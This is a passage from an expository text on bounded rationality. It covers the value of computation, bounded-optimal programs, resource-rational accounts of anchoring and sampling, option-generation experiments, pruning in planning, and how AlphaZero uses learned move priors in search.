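None of this justifies the answers about Dick. The experimenters stated how many engineers the group contained, so nobody had to estimate the number from a small sample. Ignoring it discarded information without reducing variance. The wording of a problem does matter, though. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that 16% of answers to a set of probability problems followed the laws of probability when the problems gave percentages, compared with 46% when they gave counts, such as "10 out of every 1,000 women". Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, so a better fit to the environment reduces the errors but doesn't remove them.

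### What one more thought is worth

A heuristic saves thinking time, but a decision-maker still has to choose how much to save. The delivery driver can take the main road, which takes 60 minutes, or the back road, which takes 40 minutes if it is clear and 90 if it is blocked. Clear and blocked are equally likely, so the back road averages 65 minutes, and without further thought she would take the main road.

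If she first checks the traffic, half the time she finds the back road clear and drives for 40 minutes. Otherwise she takes the main road and drives for 60. Her average falls to 50 minutes, so the check is worth making if it takes less than ten. If the back road took either 62 or 68 minutes, the check would be worthless, because nothing she could find out would change her choice.

Likewise, the *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in the action minus the loss from the time it takes. Looking further down a line helps a chess program only if the result might change its move. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise its expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberating.

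Calculating the value of each computation also takes information and thought. To work out what the check was worth, the driver needed to know the average times and probabilities for both roads, and then had to think about them. She could first ask whether that thinking was worthwhile, but answering this would take more thinking, which raises the same question again, without end. Deciding what to think about can easily be harder than making the original decision.

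### Choose the program, not the action

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a way out of this regress. They dropped the question of how long to think about each decision and asked which program a designer should install. The program produces all the machine's thoughts and actions, and the designer can judge it by how well the machine does over its working life. A machine is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program

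*l*_opt = arg max *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

where *l* ranges over all the programs that machine *M* can run, and *V* is the average score that *l* earns on that machine in the environments *E*. The score counts what the machine actually does, so a program that thinks for too long loses points for acting late.

A chess program could search every line to the end of the game and would eventually find the best move. But Russell and Subramanian remark that this might take 10^50 times too long, so the program would lose on time in a tournament. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the best expected results under tournament rules, however it chooses its moves. Such a program must exist because a computer can hold only a finite number of different programs. With 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, the limit is about 2^67,000,000. At least one of these programs has the highest expected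 score, though nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian therefore began with a simpler machine, which reads the postcodes on letters and drops each one into a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has read the current one, the current one goes into the reject bin. The machine has several reading methods, and the slower ones are more accurate. It can run them one after another and always acts on the best answer it has so far.

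Suppose a quick method of sorting letters takes one second and is right 60% of the time, and a careful one takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter scores 1, and a rejected or misplaced one scores 0.

| Program | Next letter comes at a random moment within 10 seconds | Next letter always comes after 4.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Careful only | 0.54 | 0.90 |
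| Quick, then careful | 0.69 | 0.60 |

When the deadline is uncertain, running the quick method first gives the machine an answer to use if time runs out before a slower method finishes. When the machine knows the deadline, the best program runs only the most accurate method that will finish in time. Russell and Subramanian proved this for any set of methods. They also gave procedures for finding the best sequence when the deadline is uncertain, which a designer can run before the machine starts sorting letters.

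In a simulation with 40 reading methods, the best sequence of methods scored about 7% more than the best single method on the same hardware, at the most productive speed of roughly six letters a minute. The advantage grew as the gaps between letters became less regular. The test was small and its accuracy curve was an assumption, but it shows that a designer can construct a bounded-optimal program and prove that no other program of its type does better.

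### Four times faster

For richer tasks, proving that no program is even slightly better is probably too difficult. Computer scientists have the same problem with running times and usually ignore constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian did the same. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if, for some fixed number *k*, it does at least as well in the worst case on a machine *k* times faster as any other program does on the original machine. This has to hold in all environments above some level of complexity.

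The looser standard allows a program that works whatever the deadline is. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and so on, one after another. If the deadline turns out to be 9 seconds, the program for 16 seconds is at least as good as the best one for 9. Running the series through that program takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds, which is less than four times 9, so a machine four times as fast finishes in time. Levin's universal method also doubles its running time each round, but it is slowed far more because it has to try every possible program, whereas here the designer has already supplied good programs for the fixed deadlines.

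Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If players without limits repeat the game a known number of times, each will betray the other in the last round, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory. If the number of states in each player's memory is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an almost entirely cooperative outcome can be stable. In the simplest case, a player whose memory is too small to count the rounds cannot cooperate until the last round and then betray.

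Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, also define an agent's limits by its memory. Their bounded agent has a finite number of internal states and must compress everything that has happened to it into one of them. This definition covers nearly every learning program in use, but unlike Russell and Subramanian's, it doesn't account for how long the agent takes to move between states.

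### Knowing what follows from what one knows

In most theories of rational belief, an agent is *logically omniscient*, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Probability theory, for example, gives every provable statement a probability of 1. An agent like this that understood multiplication would be certain of the prime factors of every number, so it could break ciphers that depend on factoring being hard. If it knew the rules of chess, it would also know whether White can force a win.

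No bounded agent can meet this standard. Even checking whether a set of yes-or-no beliefs is consistent is a satisfiability problem, and most researchers don't expect any method to solve every such problem quickly.

van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, describe a more modest standard from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. His minimally rational agent makes some of the sound inferences that are open to it, but not necessarily all. This fits people better, though van Rooij and her co-authors warn that a lower standard is not always easier to meet. As far as anyone knows, no fast method can answer every satisfiability problem correctly with a probability even slightly above one half.

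Restricting the problem can work better than accepting an imperfect solution. If each condition on the host's guest list has only two alternatives, such as "not Sofia, or Walter", the host can find a perfect list quickly. Inviting Sofia forces her to invite Walter, which may force another decision, and she only has to follow the chain to check for a contradiction. With three alternatives, ruling one out still leaves two to choose from, and the possibilities multiply.

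An agent that isn't logically omniscient can change its mind without new evidence, just by thinking longer. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and gradually improves those probabilities. They showed that the procedure is computable, but it is far too slow for practical use.

### Deciding on a single sample

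Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths applied the engineers' idea to human psychology and called it *resource rationality*. They built on a method of the psychologist John Anderson, who worked out which behaviour would be best for a mind with given goals in a given environment, then compared it with what people do. Lieder and Griffiths also count the time and effort that thinking takes. They look for the mental procedure that best balances these against the quality of its decisions, and predict that people will use something close to it.

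Ed Vul, Noah Goodman, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum gave an example in 2014. Many psychological models assume that people judge what is likely by imagining possibilities at random, with likelier ones coming to mind more often. Each imagined possibility is a *sample*. More samples make the judgment more accurate, so relying on one or two might seem careless.

To see why she may not be, suppose that each sample takes one unit of time and favours the right one of two answers with probability 0.7, and that she follows the majority. With three samples, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. She then has to act, which also takes time, before she faces the next decision. Her rate of correct answers is the probability that she is right divided by the total time she spends sampling and acting for each decision.

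| Samples | Chance of being right | Correct per 1,000 units if acting takes 10 | Correct per 1,000 units if acting takes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 63.6 | 13.73 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 60.3 | 14.79 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 55.8 | 15.22 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 51.4 | 15.33 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 47.4 | 15.27 |

She does best with a single sample as long as acting takes less than about 16 units. Two more samples would raise her accuracy by 8 percentage points but leave time for fewer decisions. If acting takes 50 units, each decision is slow anyway, so seven samples are best.

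This result depends on mistakes doing no harm beyond wasting time. If each wrong answer cancelled out a right one, five samples would be best even when acting takes only 10 units. A person can reasonably go with her first thought when choosing which queue to join, but a surgeon should think longer about where to cut.

Relying on one sample also produces a recognisable pattern of behaviour. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%, a person who relies on a single sample picks the first 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, rather than always picking the likelier one. Psychologists have often observed this matching and usually counted it as a mistake.

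### Anchors

People who estimate a number usually start from one they already have in mind and adjust it too little. This is the third heuristic in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or at 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

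In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues argued that stopping early may be a good use of time. In a simplified version of their account, a person's first guess is typically 40 units off, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. She loses one point for each unit of error and three for each adjustment. The first adjustment saves 20 points, the second 10 and the third 5. The fourth would save only 2.5, so she stops after three and ends up 5 units off, on the side where she started. If she lost six points for each adjustment, she would stop after two and be 10 units off. If she instead lost two points for each unit of error, she would make four adjustments and be 2.5 units off.

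Her final estimate therefore contains a predictable error, although she spent her time as well as she could. She would seem biased only to someone who judged the estimate without considering the time a better one would take.

The same four researchers also ran experiments in which they controlled the cost of time and the cost of errors separately. People adjusted less when time cost more and adjusted more when errors cost more, whether they had thought of the starting number themselves or been given it. Setting the costs in advance makes this a better test than most, because a theorist who can choose them afterwards can make almost any behaviour look optimal, as with satisficing and search costs. The results support the claim that people respond sensibly to the costs of thinking, but they don't explain why anyone would start from the number on a wheel of fortune.

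### Paying to look ahead

Planning is harder to study because the steps take place in people's heads. In 2022, Frederick Callaway and colleagues made those steps visible with a game in which players chose a route across a map. Each place on the map held a gain or a loss that stayed hidden until the player clicked there, and each click cost money. The clicks showed which possibilities a player considered, and in what order.

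Because the maps were small, Callaway's team could calculate the best planning strategy, including when to stop clicking and move. That strategy depended on the kind of map. For example, if large gains and losses occur only at the end of a route, a player should look there first. Best-first search, which always continues from the most promising place so far, was nearly optimal on some maps and clearly worse on others.

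The players changed their strategies to suit the map. The optimal model described their clicks better overall than any single heuristic did, though the players departed from it in systematic ways that the team could not fully explain. The experiment is good evidence that people adapt how they plan, but weaker evidence about planning in daily life, where people have no map with the places marked and no set charge for each step of thinking.

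### Does a heuristic explain anything?

The most serious objection to these theories comes from complexity theory. Psychologists often describe a mental ability by the problem it solves, such as finding the set of beliefs that fit together best. Many of these problems are NP-hard. A common response is that people use a fast heuristic instead of solving the problem exactly. van Rooij and colleagues argue that this response doesn't explain the ability.

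By definition, a heuristic sometimes gives a different answer from the exact solution. In those cases the psychologist's theory makes two conflicting predictions, because the description of the problem implies that people will give the exact solution and the heuristic implies that they won't. If people answer as the heuristic predicts, they were never solving the original problem, and the psychologist should describe the problem they do solve.

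Unless P equals NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem gives wrong answers on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, a program could keep the right answers to those in a table and use the heuristic for everything else, which would make it both fast and always correct.

If no fast method can always find the best guest list for the host's party, then no fast heuristic can always come within two changes of it. With 100 possible guests, only 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 lists are within two changes of the heuristic's answer, so a program could quickly check them all and find the best. Using several fast heuristics, at least one of which is right in each case, fails for a similar reason. Someone would have to pick out the right answer, and if she could do that quickly, she could solve the whole problem quickly.

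The argument about closeness, however, covers only answers that resemble the best one, whereas a decision-maker usually cares about how good an answer is. Christofides's method, for example, finds a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, even though the two trips may share few roads. A psychologist who claims only that people do nearly as well as possible can cite problems like this one, but she still has to show that the problem she is studying allows this kind of approximation, because some problems don't.

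The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford have a different reply. People may behave *as if* they had calculated the best action, just as a bird's wing suits the laws of aerodynamics although no bird does the calculations. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examined five possible meanings of this claim and found that none removes the difficulty. Neither unconscious processes nor any known physical system can solve NP-hard problems in a reasonable time. Evolution could not have stored all the answers in advance either, because people constantly understand sentences and handle situations that nobody has met before.

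### Handing the problem to evolution

Lieder and Griffiths accept that people cannot work out the best heuristic for every decision, because finding it is harder than making the decision. They propose that evolution has already solved most of this problem. Gigerenzer's toolbox also relies on evolution to match heuristics to situations. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that relying on evolution only moves the difficulty elsewhere.

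Rich and colleagues define the problem that evolution would have to solve. Given a set of situations and a measure of how good each action is in each of them, evolution must find a mental design that does well enough on average and doesn't use too many resources. They prove that this problem is NP-hard for designs that are fast by construction, including the toolbox and resource-rational minds. The proof translates a known hard problem into this one, such as dividing 30 pupils into groups of three when only certain groups are allowed.

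A frugal mind is hard to evolve because it has to ignore the right information. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 cues out of 100, and a cue's usefulness may depend on which others the mind already uses. The classical ideal is easier to evolve because its program is short. It only has to list every action, calculate the consequences and take the best, but that is hard work to repeat for every decision. Rich and colleagues conclude that resource rationality and the toolbox are no more tractable than the classical theory, since all three require something to solve an intractable problem.

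They anticipate the reply that evolution is random and imperfect. As far as anyone knows, a random process can't reliably solve such problems in a reasonable time either, and adding cultural evolution doesn't change that. But natural selection only has to favour the better of the heuristics that happen to arise, and it can keep doing this without reaching any set level of quality or finding the best. The proof is therefore compatible with people having many good heuristics, but it counts against assuming that the heuristics they have are close to optimal.

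NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases, and the world may not contain many of them. Rich and colleagues think the world must be "friendly" in some way to cognition, and perhaps to evolution. They suspect that evolution gave people the ability to put together strategies for themselves, rather than supplying every strategy. There is some evidence that people depend on friendly problems. In 2022 Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues gave people small versions of satisfiability, the traveling salesman problem and the problem of packing a bag with valuable items. The participants did worse near the threshold where such problems are also hardest for computers.

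The objection barely affects Callaway's experiment, because his team calculated the best strategy for small maps and then measured how close people came. The same is true of the anchoring studies. The objection does apply to the broader claim that people are close to optimal in general and that evolution explains why. A theorist defending that claim would have to identify what makes everyday problems easier than the worst cases and prove that it makes them easy enough. Lowering the standard from "best" to "good enough" is not sufficient by itself.

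In 2024 van Rooij and several colleagues extended the objection to machine learning by publishing a proof that producing human-like behaviour by learning from data is intractable, even under generous assumptions. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed, and that it leaves out the inductive biases that make particular learning systems better at learning some patterns than others.

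## Which options come to a human mind, from the 1990s

The players in Callaway's planning game had a map that showed every place they could go. Most experiments on decision-making likewise give people a list of options, such as two gambles or three buttons. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) pointed out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that people usually have no such list in everyday life. Someone who has just missed a train has to think of ways to spend the next hour before she can choose one.

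Experimenters supplied the options because a fixed list gave them control. They knew which options a person had turned down and could work out which would have been best. Even researchers who asked people to come up with their own options mostly kept to chess, sport and puzzles, where the rules limit what anyone can propose.

### The first idea

In chess, a grandmaster can grade any move a player thinks of. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, found that the first moves that came to skilled players' minds were usually good. Most legal moves in a typical position are poor, so these players had avoided the bad ones before consciously comparing any moves.

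In *Take The First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed that people can choose an action by taking the first option that comes to mind. They showed handball players film of an attack and froze it when the player with the ball had to act. Each participant named the first action that came to mind, listed any others, and then picked the best. They stayed with their first idea in more than 60% of cases. Players who listed fewer options made better choices and were less likely to abandon their first idea.

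Suppose a player's first idea is the best available 60% of the time, her second 25% and her third 15%. If she lists all three, the best is always among them, but listing them helps only if she then picks the best one more than 60% of the time. With a defender running at her, she may do worse than that. Taking the first idea therefore works for someone whose first ideas are usually good and who has little time to evaluate alternatives.

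The handball result does not prove that listing fewer options improves decisions, because good players may see the answer sooner, and confusing situations may produce both long lists and mistakes. The finding that better options come to mind first has held up better. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues, in *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, studied 73 children aged 6 to 13 and found that they too came up with only a few football moves, the better ones first. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, continued the handball work with a two-year study that also tracked players' eye movements.

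*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) returned to chess and found more mixed results. Its 34 players looked at four positions. For each, they had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 more to write down other candidates, and another four minutes to decide. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, graded the moves from 1 to 5. The ten masters' first candidates were better than their second and third, and their quick choices were as good as their slow ones. The 24 weaker players, many of them strong by club standards, did not reliably list better moves first, and they chose better moves when they had more time. The masters listed 3.6 candidates on average and the weakest group listed 2.8. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that experts generate fewer options. The study used only four positions, so its evidence is limited, but it suggests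 that trusting one's first idea is good advice mainly for people at the top of their field.

### Dinner after dental surgery

None of this explains how good options come to mind first. Morris, Phillips and colleagues proposed in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that the mind stores a rough value for each familiar action, averaged over past occasions. A person who has enjoyed many steaks has stored something like "steak is good". She can use this value almost instantly, but it doesn't take into account that tonight's guest is vegetarian. To allow for the guest, she has to think about how the meal would go. In their view, stored value determines which options come to mind, and thinking about the present situation determines which one she picks.

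Testing this required situations where the two kinds of value differ. In the first of nine experiments, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Then they listed every dish that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and for how well it suited the occasion.

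| Rating of the dish | Dishes that came to mind | Dishes chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the occasion: above the midpoint | 49% | 85% |
| Suits the occasion: below the midpoint | 33% | 3% |
| Liked in general: above the midpoint | 66% | About the same |
| Liked in general: below the midpoint | 13% | About the same |

People thought of dishes they liked, including many they could not eat that night, and then chose almost entirely by what they could eat. A second experiment, about cooking for a friend with similar restrictions, showed the same pattern. In a third, people also rated how often they ate each dish. Liking was a better predictor of what came to mind than frequency was, so the results don't simply reflect habit.

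The weakness of these experiments is that nobody knows which dishes a person could have thought of but didn't, so Morris's team had to estimate each dish's chance of coming to mind using only the dishes that did.

### Twelve months with prices

The next four experiments removed that problem by using the months of the year. Each month was worth 1 to 12 points, assigned at random for each person. Participants learned the values by making 132 choices between two months and seeing after each choice what both were worth. They earned money for their points.

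In the next task, participants had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and they earned more money for later letters. The experimenters stressed that the earlier points no longer mattered. Finally, participants reported which months had come to mind.

Months that had been worth more points came to mind more often. In the fourth experiment, the odds of a month coming to mind were about 1.4 times as high if it had been worth 12 points as if it had been worth 1. Among the months that came to mind, a month's old points had no detectable effect on whether the person chose it, but its third letter had a large effect.

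The effect on what came to mind is small, but the same team found it again in a preregistered repeat (with the analysis fixed in advance), in a variant, and in one half of a much larger experiment with 1,787 people. In the other half, every month lost points, and the values made no clear difference. The worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, so high value is not the only thing that brings an option to mind.

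In the last two experiments, the values people had stored in memory conflicted with the task. Some people named the meal they would most want someone to cook for them, and others named the one they would least want. People looking for a bad meal were over six times as likely to think of one they liked as people looking for a good meal were to think of one they disliked. If people were deliberately searching memory by value, they should be able to reverse the search as easily as a car buyer can switch from looking for cars under $20,000 to looking for cars over it, but they couldn't. A version with months instead of meals suggested the same thing, though Morris and colleagues call it preliminary.

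All nine experiments, with 3,972 people after exclusions, relied on participants remembering what they had thought of, and people may forget an idea they dismissed in half a second. Such forgetting is a bigger problem for counting ideas than for comparing months whose values the experimenters assigned at random.

### Missing May

In the model behind these experiments, a person first brings to mind the *K* actions with the highest stored values out of *N* possible actions. She then works out what each of those *K* is worth in the current situation and chooses the best.

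Suppose *K* is 3 and a participant in the months task learned these values. The seven months not shown have other values.

| Month | Points learned | Third letter | Place in the alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 12 | B | 2 |
| August | 11 | G | 7 |
| October | 10 | T | 20 |
| November | 4 | V | 22 |
| May | 2 | Y | 25 |

February, August and October come to mind, and she correctly picks October as the best of the three. May would have been the best answer, but she never considered it. Comparing the three more carefully wouldn't help, and neither would considering a fourth or fifth month, because May has the second-lowest stored value and would be the eleventh month she considered. Real participants didn't follow this order strictly, because the old points only changed the odds of a month coming to mind.

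Morris and colleagues used a simulation to explain why a mind might work this way. Like Vul's team in the previous section, they counted time spent thinking as time lost for acting. The simulated person has 1,025 units of time and 1,000 possible actions. Working out what an action is worth today takes one unit, and carrying it out takes 25. The table gives approximate results when stored values correlate moderately (0.5) with today's values. Value is given in standard deviations above the average action.

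| Options considered | Value of each choice | Choices in the time available | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no thought) | 1.62 | 41 | 66 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 34.2 | 83 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 29.3 | 78 |
| 40 | 2.99 | 15.8 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1 | 3 |

Considering five options is best here. Five options picked at random would total only about 40, so most of the benefit comes from the generator. In the team's own simulations with 1,000 actions, the best number of options to consider ranged from 2 to 12 whenever stored and present values were imperfectly correlated. People in the experiments typically reported considering two to four. When there were very few possible actions and the decision was slow and important, examining all of them did almost as well.

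The simulation shows why the arrangement is useful on a fairly typical day. It fails when the day is unusual, as in the months example, so a person is most likely to overlook her best option in a new job, in an emergency or after the rules have changed.

### What is normal and what is right

Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman argued more broadly in 2019 that people decide, judge blame and explain events using a small default set of possibilities, and that this set favours what is both likely and good, including morally good. In an earlier experiment, Phillips and Cushman asked people whether events in short stories were possible. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than people who had time to reflect. For example, most people would agree on reflection that a traveller stranded on the way to an airport could steal a car, but it is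 not among the first options they consider.

In 2020 Adam Bear and colleagues asked people for the first number that came to mind for various everyday behaviours, and found that it usually reflected both the average and the ideal. In a second experiment, where they controlled what people learned, the pattern of answers resembled how common each amount was multiplied by how good it was. Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people watch one, two, three and four hours of television a day, and someone who thinks less is better gives these amounts weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying the percentages by the weights gives 40, 60, 60 and 40, so two and three hours come to mind most easily, although four is the most common and one the best. Sarath Sivaprasad and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models' answers shift in a similar way from the common towards the ideal.

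This kind of moral filter saves time and probably prevents some harm. But a person who rarely thinks of dishonest moves may fail to foresee them in others, and someone raised to think that a harmless act is shameful may never consider it. The speed experiments suggest that the filter is not absolute, since people accept more possibilities once they stop to think.

### Eight ways to help a friend

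Meals and months come from fairly short lists. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) instead gave 477 people problems with no preset list of options. In one, a partner needs an expensive medicine that insurance won't cover. In another, a friend's arm is trapped in a crevice on a hike, with no phone signal nearby. Participants wrote down six or eight things they could do, one after another.

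The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the researchers could measure how much two ideas differed. Different people's first ideas were the most alike, and their later ideas varied more. People also rated their own first ideas the best, and their ratings fell steadily with each later idea.

As each person listed more ideas, however, their ideas for different problems became more alike. One participant's list for the trapped arm began with cutting it off and ended with daydreaming and concluding that nothing more could be done. For a different problem, the same person began with paying the difference and went on to calling the police and doing nothing. People seem to start with ideas that fit the problem and, when these run out, turn to ones that would fit almost any problem.

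The decline in people's own ratings is the best supported of these results, because it appeared in both experiments that collected them. The team also used a program trained on tweets to score how positive each idea sounded. These scores fell too, but their correlation with people's ratings was only 0.28, so they are a weak measure of whether an idea would work. The paper's strong correlations are between averages for six or eight positions in the list, so they are little guide to any single person, and some people's fifth idea will be their best.

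People also differ in how many ideas they have. *Option generation in decision making* used problems such as how to raise money for a charity that has lost its public funding. It concluded that coming up with options depends on a general ability to produce ideas as well as on retrieving options from memory.

### Stopping at a loss

When a decision has several steps, a person also has to choose which sequences of moves to consider. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied this with six boxes on a screen. From each box, the player could press one of two keys to move to one of two others, and each move won or lost a set number of points. Forty-six volunteers planned two to eight moves ahead, which gave them 4 to 256 possible sequences to choose from. One move won 140 points, and a few lost a large amount, which was 140 points for one group, 100 for another and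 70 for the third.

The players tended to stop thinking about a sequence once they reached a large loss. Stopping there can save nearly half the work in a small decision tree, but it leaves out whatever comes after the loss. Alpha-beta pruning, by contrast, discards only lines that cannot change a chess program's choice.

In the model that Huys's team fitted to the choices, a player values a sequence as

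value = next gain or loss + (1 − *γ*) × value of the rest

where *γ* is the chance that she stops looking at that point. It can be higher after a large loss than elsewhere. Suppose one route loses 70 and then wins 140, for a true total of 70, and another wins 20 twice, for a total of 40. If she stops 60% of the time after a large loss and 20% of the time otherwise, the first route seems worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, and the second 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. She takes the second route and gives up 30 points.

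For 40 of the 46 players, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after large losses than elsewhere. When the loss was 140, stopping there did not reduce their earnings, because an equally good route always avoided it. When the loss was 70, the best route often went through it, yet the players were no less likely to stop there, so they earned less. They would accept the loss in a three-move problem but avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. Dislike of losses did not fully explain the pruning, which remained when the model allowed each player to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

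Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, found the same pruning in 61 new people. The original experiment had also linked pruning to mild symptoms of depression, but this link did not reappear. Thirty people with depression pruned about as much as 31 without it. The new experiment used only the loss of 140, so it confirmed that people prune but did not retest whether they still do so when it costs them money. Some researchers worked on both experiments.

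People also shorten plans in other ways. Faulkner and colleagues describe a 2015 study by mostly the same team, which found that players broke sequences of more than three moves into shorter ones and reused solutions they had already worked out.

### A map with most things missing

A planner can also leave out parts of the problem before she starts. Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people plan on a simplified map that includes only the details worth keeping in mind:

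value of a map = how well the resulting plan works − cost of the details in it

Suppose three roads are closed, and keeping each closure in mind takes the driver effort equivalent to two minutes of driving. One closure is a bridge on her usual route, and knowing about it saves her 15 minutes. The other two are on the far side of town, and knowing about them saves her no time. A mental map with only the bridge closure is worth 15 − 2 = 13 minutes, a map with all three is worth 15 − 6 = 9, and a map with none is worth 0.

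Ho's team had people move a marker through mazes with several obstacles and afterwards asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People noticed and remembered the obstacles that the best simplified map would include, and tended to overlook the rest. This is good evidence that they ignored details selectively. The theory does not explain how people know what to ignore, because calculating the best simplified map takes more work than planning on the full one.

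Attention may be part of the answer. In 2025 Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming used similar mazes and found that obstacles close to each other tended to enter or drop out of awareness together. People simplified a maze more successfully when the relevant obstacles were all on one side. This suggests that a planner's mental map depends on where things are as well as on which of them matter.

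### Do experts look further ahead?

Early studies of chess masters suggested that they recognise good moves and look no further ahead than amateurs. Chess is so complex that it is hard to estimate how far ahead a player is thinking, so in 2023 Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a search model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by their visible features, extends the most promising lines of play, drops poor ones and sometimes omits a feature.

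In this model, stronger players searched deeper, and players searched deeper as they practised. This held both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile phone app. Depth is inferred from the players' moves, but the model also predicted how long players took and where they looked, which makes the inference more believable. Stronger players also noticed and remembered the features of a position more accurately.

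Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet, whose work is cited in the 2022 study of chess intuition, had already found that skilled players search more and look further ahead than weaker players. Early studies may have missed this because they mostly compared players who were all fairly strong, and because a master may stop early in an easy position once she has seen the answer. Recognition gives experts better moves to consider, as Newell and Simon thought, but the best players also search those moves more thoroughly.

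### When a good idea blocks a better one

Knowledge can also keep people from seeing a better option. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, one can measure 100 by filling the 127-unit jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After several puzzles that needed this method, people received jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure 20. Most used the same method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20) and missed the shorter answer, 23 − 3. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, from the German word for a mental set.

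Years of practice may make experts more likely to settle on a familiar option and miss a better one. Bilalić (2008), with Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet, gave chess players positions that could be won by a famous checkmate in five moves or an unfamiliar one in three. Many strong players found the famous mate and missed the quicker one. When the researchers altered the position so that the famous mate no longer worked, similar players found the quicker one. The familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The very best players were the least affected.

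The same three researchers then tracked players' eyes. After finding the familiar mate, the players said they were searching for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in that mate. Although they were sincerely trying to widen their search, the first idea still determined what they looked at. Asking people to consider alternatives may therefore achieve less than it seems to, even when they believe they are doing so.

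Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold confirmed this with other players and positions in 2013. Players who settled for a good but familiar move kept looking at it, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. In other positions, where the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts avoided it and shifted their gaze to the rest of the board.

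## Learned proposals in game programs and language models, from 2016

Strong chess players learn over years of play which moves to consider first. Deep Blue did not learn this, because its designers wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand. From 2016, programs that learn which moves to consider first overtook the best players and programs in board games, and language models now use the same approach to write text.

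### Where AlphaZero looks

A typical position in the board game Go allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that game programmers had learned to try every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which appeared in 2006, skips some moves by design. It samples lines of play and returns most often to those that have gone well. It worked much better in Go, but for years the programs stayed at the level of strong amateurs.

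The company DeepMind then combined this search with neural networks that proposed moves and evaluated positions. Its program AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Experts had expected such a win to be at least another ten years away.

Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position as input. The network acts as the generator by giving each move a probability, called the move's *prior*, and as the evaluator by estimating the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

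AlphaZero searches by running simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every position along the way, it takes the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average estimated result of the simulations that have tried the move, *n* is the number of those simulations, and *P* is the move's prior. *N* is the total number of simulations for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus that favours moves with a high prior and shrinks as the program tries them. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has run 25 simulations.

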